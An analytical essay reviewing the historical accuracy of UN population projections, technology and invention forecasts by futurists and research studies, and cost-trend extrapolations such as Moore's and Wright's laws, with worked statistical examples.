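The National Research Council compared UN projections of the world's population in 2000, made from 1958 onward, with the UN's later estimate of 6.06 billion. All of the projections were too high, by an average of 2.8 percent, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster than earlier trends had suggested. The 1958 projection was 6.28 billion, or 3.6 percent too high. The 1968 projection had the largest error, at 7 percent, and the 1996 projection was 1 percent too high.

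Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) extended the comparison to 2020, using UN projections from 1968 onward. Most were within 1 to 2 percent of the latest estimates, many were within 1 percent, and none was off by more than 5 percent. An error of 1 percent is about the smallest anyone can check, since the UN and US Census Bureau estimates of the 2023 population differed by 0.8 percent.

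The 5 percent maximum conflicts with the 7 percent that the National Research Council found for 1968. Part of the gap may arise because both reviews measured errors against the UN's latest estimate, and the UN keeps revising its estimates of the past. Between 1951 and 1996 it changed its figure for the world's 1950 population seventeen times.

The 1968 projection's error also grew with the horizon. For 1980 it was 4.46 billion against an actual 4.44 billion, an error of half a percent, but for 2000 it was 7 percent too high. Even the 7 percent understates the error, because the population was already about 3.5 billion in 1968. The UN was really forecasting growth, and its projected growth between 1968 and 2000 was about 17 percent too high.

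The earliest projections were probably worse. Our World in Data cites the demographer Nico Keilman's finding that projections from the 1950s were often more than 10 percent off. The 1958 projection came much closer for the year 2000, but this may have been partly luck. Keyfitz scored projections by their growth rates and found that UN projections from the late 1960s had only about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s, yet the 1968 projection missed the 2000 total by nearly twice as much as the 1958 one. A projection can have too much growth in one decade and too little in another and still come close to the total for a single year.

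### Single countries

The National Research Council pooled ten sets of projections for individual countries, made between 1974 and 1992. The average error was just under 5 percent five years ahead and grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years. The median error was smaller. The table's intermediate values are calculated from the rates of error growth given in the review.

| Years ahead | Average error | Median error |
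| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 7% | 4% |
| 15 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 12% | 8% |
| 25 | 15% | 10% |
| 30 | 17% | 12% |

The median column shows that about half of the country projections made 25 years ahead came within 10 percent of the actual population. The average error is higher than the median because a few countries had very large errors, some above 50 percent.

Projections were least accurate for small countries. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 19 percent for countries with under a million people and 4 percent for those with 100 million or more. Forecasters take more care over large countries, and sudden migration can greatly change a small country's population. In the Middle East and North Africa, projections 25 years ahead were off by almost 25 percent on average, partly because nobody had foreseen how many workers would move to the oil-rich states.

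Some of the error came from wrong estimates of the population at the start of the forecast. Demographers often had to work from old or incomplete censuses, and their starting figures were off by about 3 percent on average. Nigeria's 1991 census led demographers to cut their estimates of its population by almost 30 percent. Such starting errors accounted for at least 60 percent of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10 percent in thirty-year ones, where wrong assumptions about births, deaths and migration mattered more.

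The average country error in population projections for the year 2000 fell from 18 percent in a 1972 forecast to 4 percent in a 1994 one, mostly because the later forecast covered fewer years. Demographers had improved in the 1950s and 1960s, but when the National Research Council compared forecasts of equal length, it found only weak signs of improvement after 1970.

Projections of world population are more accurate than projections for individual countries because the country errors partly cancel. If two countries each have 100 million people, and the projection for one is 10 percent too high and for the other 8 percent too low, the average error is 9 percent but their combined total is only 1 percent off. If 100 countries of equal size had independent errors of about 15 percent each, their total would typically be off by about 1.5 percent. Migration errors cancel completely in the world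 total, since everyone who leaves one country arrives in another.

Errors that countries share do not cancel out. In the 1972 forecast, the average country error was 18 percent ignoring direction, and 8 percent too high after overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The remaining 8 percent reflects mistakes that demographers made about many countries at once, such as expecting fertility to fall too slowly. The accuracy of past world projections is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a projection for one country, and anyone adding up many forecasts should check whether they share the same mistake.

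### Low and high variants

The UN has long published low and high variants of its population projections alongside the medium one. In 1995 it had these projections for 212 countries. Ten years later, the reported population fell between the low and high variants in only about 20 percent of those countries, little better than the coverage of EIA's side cases in energy.

The variants were too narrow because they differ in their assumptions about fertility, which over ten years can change only the number of children under ten. All three also start from the same population figure, so a country whose census was off by 3 percent could be outside the range from the start. Over these ten years, though, wrong growth rates caused more error than wrong starting figures.

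One can work backward from the 2005 figures to find how wide the ranges should have been. A range that runs from the medium variant divided by k to the medium variant multiplied by k allows for the same proportional error in each direction. To contain 95 percent of the outcomes, k has to be about 1.11 for a country of a billion people and about 1.45 for a country of 100,000. The range would then be 900 million to 1.11 billion for a projection of 1 billion, and 69,000 to 145,000 for a projection of 100,000.

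If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these factors imply that about 94 percent of ten-year projections for the largest countries would be within 10 percent of the actual population, compared with about 40 percent for the smallest. The 40 percent figure is probably too low, because a few refugee crises can widen a 95 percent range without much affecting the typical small country. The factors also come from a single decade and were chosen to fit it. Only China and India had anywhere near a billion people in 1995, so the factor of 1.11 for the largest countries is based on very little data. Still, planners can use the factors to get a range with a stated probability.

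### Why births are hard to forecast

Projections of the number of people aged about 15 to 64 in a major world region were rarely off by more than 2 percent. The errors were concentrated among the very young and the very old. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN overestimated the number of children under five by 12 percent and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12 percent. Demographers expected more births than occurred and expected old people to die sooner than they did.

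For a country's total population, the National Research Council found that fertility errors mattered three to four times as much as mortality errors. Migration errors mattered at least as much as fertility errors, and the projections got the direction of net migration right in only 60 percent of cases. But the effect of migration errors stayed about the same however far ahead the projection went, while the effect of fertility errors grew, because an error in the number of births also changes the number of parents 30 years later.

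The yearly birth rate also falls when many couples postpone having children at once, even if they eventually have as many as they would have otherwise. Demographers can't tell at the time whether the births are delayed or will never happen.

South Korea has had both problems. Its statistics office, Statistics Korea, publishes low, medium and high variants. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* reports that the medium variant projected 450,000 births for 2022 in the office's 2010–2060 projections and 411,000 in its 2015–2065 projections. The actual number was just under 250,000. The first projection was about 80 percent too high, and the second, made with five more years of data, was about two-thirds too high. The low variants, 320,000 and then 351,000, were also too high. The office had raised the low variant while cutting the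 medium one, which narrowed the gap between them.

The same projections were almost exactly right about old people. Both medium variants put the share of the population aged 65 and over in 2022 at 17.2 percent, and the actual share was 17.4 percent. That is a hit with any sensible tolerance but a miss by the coverage test, because the variants ran only from 17.1 to 17.3 percent. The large error on births hardly affected that year's total population, because the roughly 200,000 projected births that did not happen equal about 0.4 percent of 52 million people.

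Statistics Korea also kept forecasting that fertility would soon recover. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates.

| Forecast made in | Lowest fertility rate | Year of the low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1.18 | 2016 |
| 2019 | 0.86 | 2021 |
| 2021 | 0.70 | 2024 |
| 2023 | 0.65 | 2025 |
| What happened | 0.72 | 2023 |

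The early forecasts soon proved wrong. In 2019 Statistics Korea forecast 292,000 births for 2020, but there were 272,000, according to KED Global's *Dwindling population*. While the 2021 forecast was still current, the budget office of South Korea's parliament pointed out that every projection had included a rebound and that fertility had fallen short of the forecasts since 2015. Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'* reports that the budget office calculated that, if the fertility rate stayed at 0.7, there would be 1.25 million fewer children under 15 in 2040 than Statistics Korea had projected.

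In December 2023 Statistics Korea also lowered its forecast, projecting that the fertility rate would fall to 0.65 in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). Instead the rate rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, above even the government's optimistic case of 0.75 for 2025, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026). After years of forecasts that were too high, the medium variant for 2025 was nearly 20 percent too low. The 2021 forecast, which it had replaced, turned out to be the closest of the four. Adjusting the 2021 forecast downward to account for the office's past optimism would have made it less accurate, just as correcting EIA's Reference cases for past bias often did.

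The recovery continued in the first nine months of 2026, when births were 14.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The fertility rate in the third quarter was 0.9. The ministry responsible for the figures credits more marriages, a larger population in their 30s and warmer attitudes toward having children. Demographers could have used age tables to predict the larger population in their 30s decades ago, but not the change in attitudes. It's too early to say that the rise will last, since marriages in September were 11.7 percent lower than a year before.

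In its current medium variant, the UN assumes that South Korea's fertility rate will recover slowly, reaching 1 by the middle of the century and 1.3 by 2100, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026). Even with that recovery, the population falls from 52 million to 22 million. The rate in the latest quarter is already close to the level the UN expects around 2050, but one quarter is weak evidence about a projection that runs for another 74 years.

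### Ranges with probabilities

To produce the probability intervals it now publishes, the UN fits statistical models to each country's history and uses them to generate several thousand possible paths for fertility and life expectancy. It then uses the cohort-component method to calculate the population each path would produce in each year. The 80 percent interval leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of these results. In the 2024 revision, the UN Population Division treated migration this way for all countries for the first time. Migration was one of the largest sources of error in the old projections.

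These probabilities can change a lot. In 2024 the UN Population Division put the chance that world population would peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. A well-calibrated forecaster sometimes revises an estimate that much, but not often, because her later probabilities should average out to her earlier one. Of the events she rates at 30 percent, at most three in eight (0.30 divided by 0.80) can later reach 80 percent. One such change is therefore mild evidence that the earlier estimate was overconfident.

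The UN's central projection has changed as well. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. Its 2022 revision projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s, and its 2024 revision projected a peak of about 10.3 billion, followed by a decline to 10.2 billion in 2100. According to United Nations (2024), the new figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN had expected a decade before, mostly because fertility fell faster than anticipated in some of the most populous countries. The UN usually issues a revision every two years, but in October 2026 its Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as the latest.

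The intervals are too new for anyone to check how often they contain the actual outcome 20 or 30 years ahead. For now, statisticians can fit the same models only to older data, for example up to 1990, and count how many later outcomes fall inside the resulting intervals. This test is weaker than it looks because the models' designers already knew what happened after 1990.

The 2024 revision covers 237 countries and areas, so if its 80 percent intervals are well calibrated, about 190 outcomes should fall inside them in any given future year. About 42 of 212 outcomes fell between the old low and high variants. A pandemic or a worldwide fall in births could still push many countries out of the new intervals at once.

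## How often did predicted computers and other inventions arrive on time?

Energy and population forecasters estimate the future size of something that already exists. Predictions of inventions are event forecasts, which claim that a named thing will exist or happen by a certain date. The thing may arrive late or never. Researchers have checked well over a thousand of these claims, and in most of the collections they scored, between a third and a half came true. Forecasts about computers did better, and those of some famous futurists did far worse.

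### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Kahn and Wiener called the 100 innovations on their 1967 list "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". After the century ended, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel check all of them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had materialized, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had materialized. The other grades were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

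This rule combines whether the invention arrived with how impressive the prediction was. If five judges give a 2 and three give a 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thought it had come true. Four 1s and four 3s average exactly 2, so that forecast passes although only half the panel thought it had come true.

About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated ones included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, later graded the list and found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred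 by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. A scorer who accepted near misses could therefore have reported 74 percent.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, such as materials, aerospace, health and the environment. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against 50 percent or less in every other field. Some of that gap could be luck, because the best of nine small groups will usually look good. If each field had 11 forecasts, each with a 45 percent chance of being correct, any one field would get nine or more right only 1.5 percent of the time, but at least one of the nine fields would do so about 13 percent of the time.

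Muehlhauser accepts Albright's scoring and asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Their claim that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates is ambiguous, but they also published a second list of 25 possibilities that they thought "substantially less likely" and called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they put every innovation on the main list above 83 percent. That would make them hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

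The inference could be wrong, because a main list averaging 75 percent and a second list averaging 50 percent would also fit the wording. But 75 percent is still far above 45 percent, as is almost any probability that a reader would call "very likely".

### Two larger collections

The US Defense Department hired the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, to build a baseline against which to compare new forecasting methods. Fye and colleagues published the results of the first project, which checked about 300 technology forecasts against what happened. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its subject, its country of origin and the kind of publication it came from. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than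 long-range ones.

The firm then extended the work to 300 documents and 2,279 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Analysts judged 2,092 of the forecasts specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a theoretical random guess.

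Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy covered only forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on technology and other subjects, such as population and the economy. Open Philanthropy chose the source documents partly for their analytical rigor, so they are not a random sample. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435. They looked for at least two independent sources on each, but accepted one authoritative source for 15 percent. A senior analyst reviewed the results.

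Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and one made in 1967 for 2000 succeeded if it happened between about 1990 and 2010. The percentages below are calculated from her counts and leave out 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

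| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at any time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |
| All, including two small groups | 423 | 36% | 56% |

The overall hit rate was 36 percent. Counting every predicted event that had happened by the time Mullins's team checked, however far outside the window, would raise it to 56 percent. Technology forecasts had a hit rate of 37 percent, about the same as the whole collection, and economic forecasts had the lowest, at 18 percent.

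Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's data, experts were the worst at both, but nearly all of her expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Gordon and Helmer. Her results for the other methods also depend on a few documents, though to a lesser degree. The three documents that used quantitative trends had hit rates of 68, 43 and 20 percent, so it's unclear how much of that method's advantage came from the one good document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*.

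Even the score for NASA's *Outlook for Space* calls for some caution. The analysts recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed, and 79 percent of those in the NASA document needed a moderate amount, the highest share of any document in the study. Generous interpretation may have raised NASA's score, although Gordon and Helmer's forecasts also needed a lot of interpretation and still scored poorly.

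Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that how far ahead a forecast was made had no effect on its accuracy. The hit rate was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for those of 11 to 20 years and 37 percent for longer ones. This is partly because her rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. With a fixed tolerance of three years, the longer forecasts would almost certainly have done worse.

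Mullins also compared these results with a random guess, which she calculated would succeed 21 percent of the time. The guesser picks a date up to 36 years ahead for an event that will happen within 59 years. The average pick is about 18 years ahead, which gives a window of 11 or 12 years for a correct guess, or about a fifth of the 59. Open Philanthropy did not find this baseline convincing, or the one that Fye and colleagues used. One weakness is that the guesser's event always happens, whereas 44 percent of the real forecasts named something that didn't.

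Her conclusion that all the methods beat the guess also goes too far, since expert opinion scored 17 percent and the guess scored 21 percent. Her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing. Its failure to show that for 58 expert forecasts is not evidence that the experts did better. Both kinds of trend analysis, the models, and the scenarios did beat the guess by more than chance would explain.

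### Late, early or never

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. Neither finding refutes the common belief that predicted inventions come late, because researchers can calculate a timing error only for an event that has happened. Mullins's timing figures cover 236 forecasts and leave out the 187 whose events had not happened, so they understate how late predicted events tend to be. A few of the 187 could never have come true late, because they claimed that an existing situation would still hold in a given year. But most of the documents date from before 1985, so the typical missing event was long overdue when she checked.

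So the finding holds only for predicted events that do happen, and a planner reading a forecast doesn't yet know whether the event will. She should allow for a large chance that it never happens, and treat early and late arrival as about equally likely if it does.

Vague wording may also make some forecasts look too cautious. The events predicted by Gordon and Helmer's experts that did happen came about six years earlier than forecast, on average. One forecast was that the military would be using a lightweight rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had been around since 1942. Mullins's analysts assumed they were probably misreading such forecasts. If the experts meant something more advanced, a scorer who accepts a simpler device will record an early arrival.

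### Kurzweil and other futurists

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted ever faster technological change, has one of the most disputed records of any forecaster. In 1999 he published 147 predictions for 2009, which he later reviewed himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Hines's *More on technological forecasting accuracy* gives Kurzweil's results: 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that his admirers often quote.

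Other people have scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that one group of outside judges rated 42 percent of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. For a second group, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. His predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarizes a 2020 assessment that rated 52 percent of them flatly false and found almost three times as many false or weakly false predictions as true or weakly true ones. Luu arrived at 7 percent for a different set of predictions, a Wikipedia list cited as evidence in an article praising Kurzweil's 86 percent.

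Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how judges score predictions that make several claims. Suppose a prediction has three independent parts, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. A judge who requires all three to be right will count the prediction as correct about 51 percent of the time, while one who requires only two will do so about 90 percent of the time. The number of predictions counted can also vary. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier count by Kurzweil in which 89 of 108 predictions were entirely correct.

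Futurists who grade their own forecasts tend to score well. Hines rated 66 percent of his own group's forecasts from the 1990s correct, and Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, gave himself about 67 percent. Hines said he put on his "tough grading hat" to rate Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

Luu took most of the other futurists in the comparison from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, to avoid choosing them for their results. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent. Several others wrote too vaguely to score. None of the futurists on the list had a good record, so Luu added people remembered for good predictions, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent. Luu acknowledges that this second group is biased. Its members mostly knew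 their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. They may still be useful as examples of method, but their scores are weak evidence of how often such people are right.

Karnofsky had a better way of avoiding hindsight. He had an interest in the result, because he was arguing that people should take forecasts of advanced AI seriously. But he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, and commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from their nonfiction. Arb collected about a third of what they had written and extracted every prediction it could find. The predictions below looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, and the last two columns show the results if those count as misses or as hits.

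| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Ambiguous as misses | Ambiguous as hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov could therefore have been right about a third of the time or more than half, depending on how 14 unclear cases are counted. The dates are also uncertain, because most of the predictions had none and Arb usually filled in the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

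Scores can also depend on the judge. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article. The model found 12 to 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a typical run, 10 matched predictions in Arb's set, and the model gave 7 of those the same score as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's, so agreement between independent judges may be lower.

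Even forecasts made a year ahead often miss. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes forecasts for the coming year and later grades them. By its own grading, 53 percent of 59 forecasts came true, or 66 percent with partial credit.

### Did falling costs make computing easier to predict?

Albright argues that Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts succeeded because the underlying technologies had been getting steadily better and cheaper, as anyone could see in 1967. The best known of these trends is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Cheaper components made new applications possible and let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Forecasters could therefore look ahead to what people would do with much cheaper computing.

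Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, so Albright's result is less likely to be luck. They add that they could not explain the difference from their data. In Mullins's data, quantitative trend forecasts had the highest hit rate of any method with a reasonably large sample, though there are doubts about the documents the forecasts came from.

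But forecasters in 1967 could see trends in other fields too. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone who had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Alvin Toffler did something like this in his 1970 book *Future Shock*. As Luu recounts, he listed top travel speeds of 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and then 18,000 for astronauts in orbit, and invited readers to imagine the rest. That trend was about to stop, so a visible trend was not enough to make a field predictable. When Albright identified computing's trend as a lasting one, it had already continued for another 33 years.

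Kay adds that electronics was the one area where the same projection would have fallen short. This may explain part of the 80 percent, because Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had a deadline but no earliest date. A computer application that arrived in 1980 counted as a hit, no matter how much later they had expected it. Under Mullins's rule, a 1967 forecast for the year 2000 would have been a miss if the event happened in 1980. Forecasts with only a deadline are therefore more likely to count as hits in fields that move faster than people expect than in other fields.

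The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Businesses were already using computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" required an existing practice to spread, while human hibernation required a medical breakthrough. Kurzweil relied on the trend toward faster and cheaper computing more than almost anyone and still missed most of his targets for 2019, so the trend alone isn't enough to predict what will happen. Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curves and ignored the mechanisms behind them, at a time when chip engineers already expected some of the gains to slow.

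A steadily falling cost is still a reason to give a forecast better odds if the predicted thing depends directly on that cost and the people who understand the technology expect the fall to continue. Albright's 80 percent overstates the improvement because of the deadlines and the easier targets.

### Easy predictions and missing probabilities

Anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting only things that are nearly certain. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent in Luu's comparison, mostly by making very conservative predictions and by betting against people who had made rash ones. Very different sets of predictions can also have the same hit rate. Fifty claims with a 95 percent chance each and 50 with a 5 percent chance each will produce about 50 hits, and so will 100 claims with a 50 percent chance each. Karnofsky cites hit rates of 76 and 37 percent from two other evaluations and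 says they are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how difficult the predictions were.

Arb tried to correct for this by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no existing trend suggested. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right 48 percent of the time and Heinlein 6 percent. Clarke was right 58 percent of the time, better than his score on all predictions. That may be chance, since only 24 of his difficult predictions could be scored. It may also mean that people find it hard to judge, decades later, how surprising a prediction would have seemed.

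Muehlhauser notes that a 1967 poll of experts on the same 100 innovations would have provided a proper comparison for Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent. No such poll exists, so nobody knows whether other informed people would have done better or worse.

Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities, so we can't test their calibration either. Karnofsky thinks readers often confuse being overconfident with being uninformative. He grants that past forecasters were overconfident, but argues that getting 40 to 50 percent of interesting long-range predictions right is still useful. His argument fits Asimov reasonably well and Heinlein less well, and it fits Kahn and Wiener, at 45 percent, only if their predictions were hard. Open Philanthropy adds that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate or to state their confidence, because usually nobody had planned to check the results.

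## How reliable are extrapolated trends such as Moore's law?

Albright credited the success of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts to a visible trend of better and cheaper components. Forecasters can also project such a trend directly, without predicting what people will invent with it. Researchers can test this method, trend extrapolation, more thoroughly than most forecasting methods, because a fixed rule can generate thousands of forecasts from old data. For technology costs, such rules have given nearly unbiased forecasts up to about ten years ahead, with wide margins of error. Some trends also stop, as when processor clock speeds fell far behind the chip industry's projections in the mid-2000s while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

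Sources give different doubling times for Moore's law, which is named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives two years, while the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a planning document that chip companies wrote together, gives 18 months. Over ten years, the number of transistors would grow 32-fold at the first rate and about 100-fold at the second. Both trends are exponential, meaning that the quantity changes by the same percentage each year and its logarithm follows a straight line. Researchers also use the name "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year.

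### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond worked with y, the logarithm of a technology's cost, and described it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shock n(t) is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20 percent more expensive this year, next year's price starts from the higher level. The older method fits a straight line to the data and predicts that the cost will return to that line. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

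To forecast the cost τ years ahead, one takes the latest figure and adds τ years of average change:

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

Here μ̂ is the average yearly change over the past m years. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from possible error in the rate estimated from the past m years, which the forecast repeats every year. A longer record reduces only this second term. The typical error 20 years ahead is 10K with five years of data and 6.3K with 20 years, and even a perfect estimate of the rate would leave 4.5K. Some trends that people now extrapolate in AI have records of only a few years.

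### How well the predicted errors matched the real ones

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year with at least six years of data behind it, they forecast costs in later years using only the six years of data up to that point. This gave 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, where a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next, and with θ = 0.63 the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon. This match is weaker evidence for their model because they chose 0.63 to produce it. The average θ they estimated from the individual cost records was only 0.25,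 which gave predicted errors that were too small. Still, they adjusted only one number to fit 20 horizons, and the shape of the error distribution fit as well.

The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although far fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. Errors shrank as the record used to make the forecasts grew from 4 to 16 years, roughly as the formula predicts. This suggests that rates of progress did not change often, since frequent changes would have made the older data less useful.

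Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, which they judged from the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have done this. The 13 products they dropped include nuclear power, whose cost rose steeply, and crude oil, whose cost had no clear trend. Their error estimates therefore apply best to a technology already known to be improving, and less well to a new one whose cost might rise as nuclear power's did.

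### A worked example

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, their price had fallen about 10 percent a year (a drift of −0.10), with a volatility K of 0.15. Extrapolating that trend gives a forecast of 0.82·exp(−0.5), or about $0.50, for 2018 and 0.82·exp(−1.5), or about $0.18, for 2028.

For the five-year forecast, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15·√(5 + 25/33), or 0.36, on the logarithmic scale. An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, a factor of 1.59, so it runs from $0.31 to $0.79. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises the standard deviation to 0.47 and widens the range.

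| Years ahead | Forecast | 80% range, independent shocks | 80% range, θ = 0.63 | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (2018) | $0.50 | $0.31–0.79 | $0.27–0.91 | $0.20–1.25 |
| 10 (2023) | $0.30 | $0.15–0.60 | $0.12–0.77 | $0.07–1.26 |
| 15 (2028) | $0.18 | $0.07–0.45 | $0.05–0.62 | $0.03–1.17 |

Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel costs assumes that 63 percent of each year's random shock carries over into the next year's change (θ = 0.63). The top of the 80 percent forecast range is about three times the bottom after 5 years and eleven times after 15. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent. If the shocks were independent from year to year, the chance would have been about 1 percent.

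The central figure here is a median forecast. The modal forecast for 2028 would be much lower, at about $0.07.

By 2023 panels cost about $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, which is roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast of $0.30 was about 30 percent too high, which is outside a 20 percent tolerance, but the actual cost was well inside the 80 percent range.

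### Time or experience?

Moore's law predicts progress from time alone, but progress could also depend on how much people produce. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of airplanes fell by a constant percentage each time total past production doubled. This relationship, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, is popular with governments because it implies that they can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

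Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies by forecasting from past data. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fit past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas, so the technology being forecast mattered much more than the formula used.

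Wright's law and Moore's law were almost equally accurate because production of most technologies grew exponentially. Solar panel prices have fallen about 20 percent with each doubling of total capacity, according to Our World in Data. If capacity grows 40 percent a year, prices fall about 10 percent a year, and a time trend like Moore's law fits just as well. If growth slows to 10 percent a year, Wright's law implies that prices will fall only 3 percent a year, while Moore's law still implies 10 percent.

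Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found that experience curves (Wright's law) and time trends (Moore's law) performed similarly for 51 products. They gave the experience curves the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. An earlier study by Alberth had found experience curves vastly better than time trends. Lafond and colleagues show that when production grows at a constant rate, the two methods have the same expected error. Wright's law has an advantage only if past growth in production was uneven, because forecasters can then separate the effect of production from that of time. Lafond and colleagues also caution that lower prices may cause higher production, rather than the reverse, because people buy more when prices fall.

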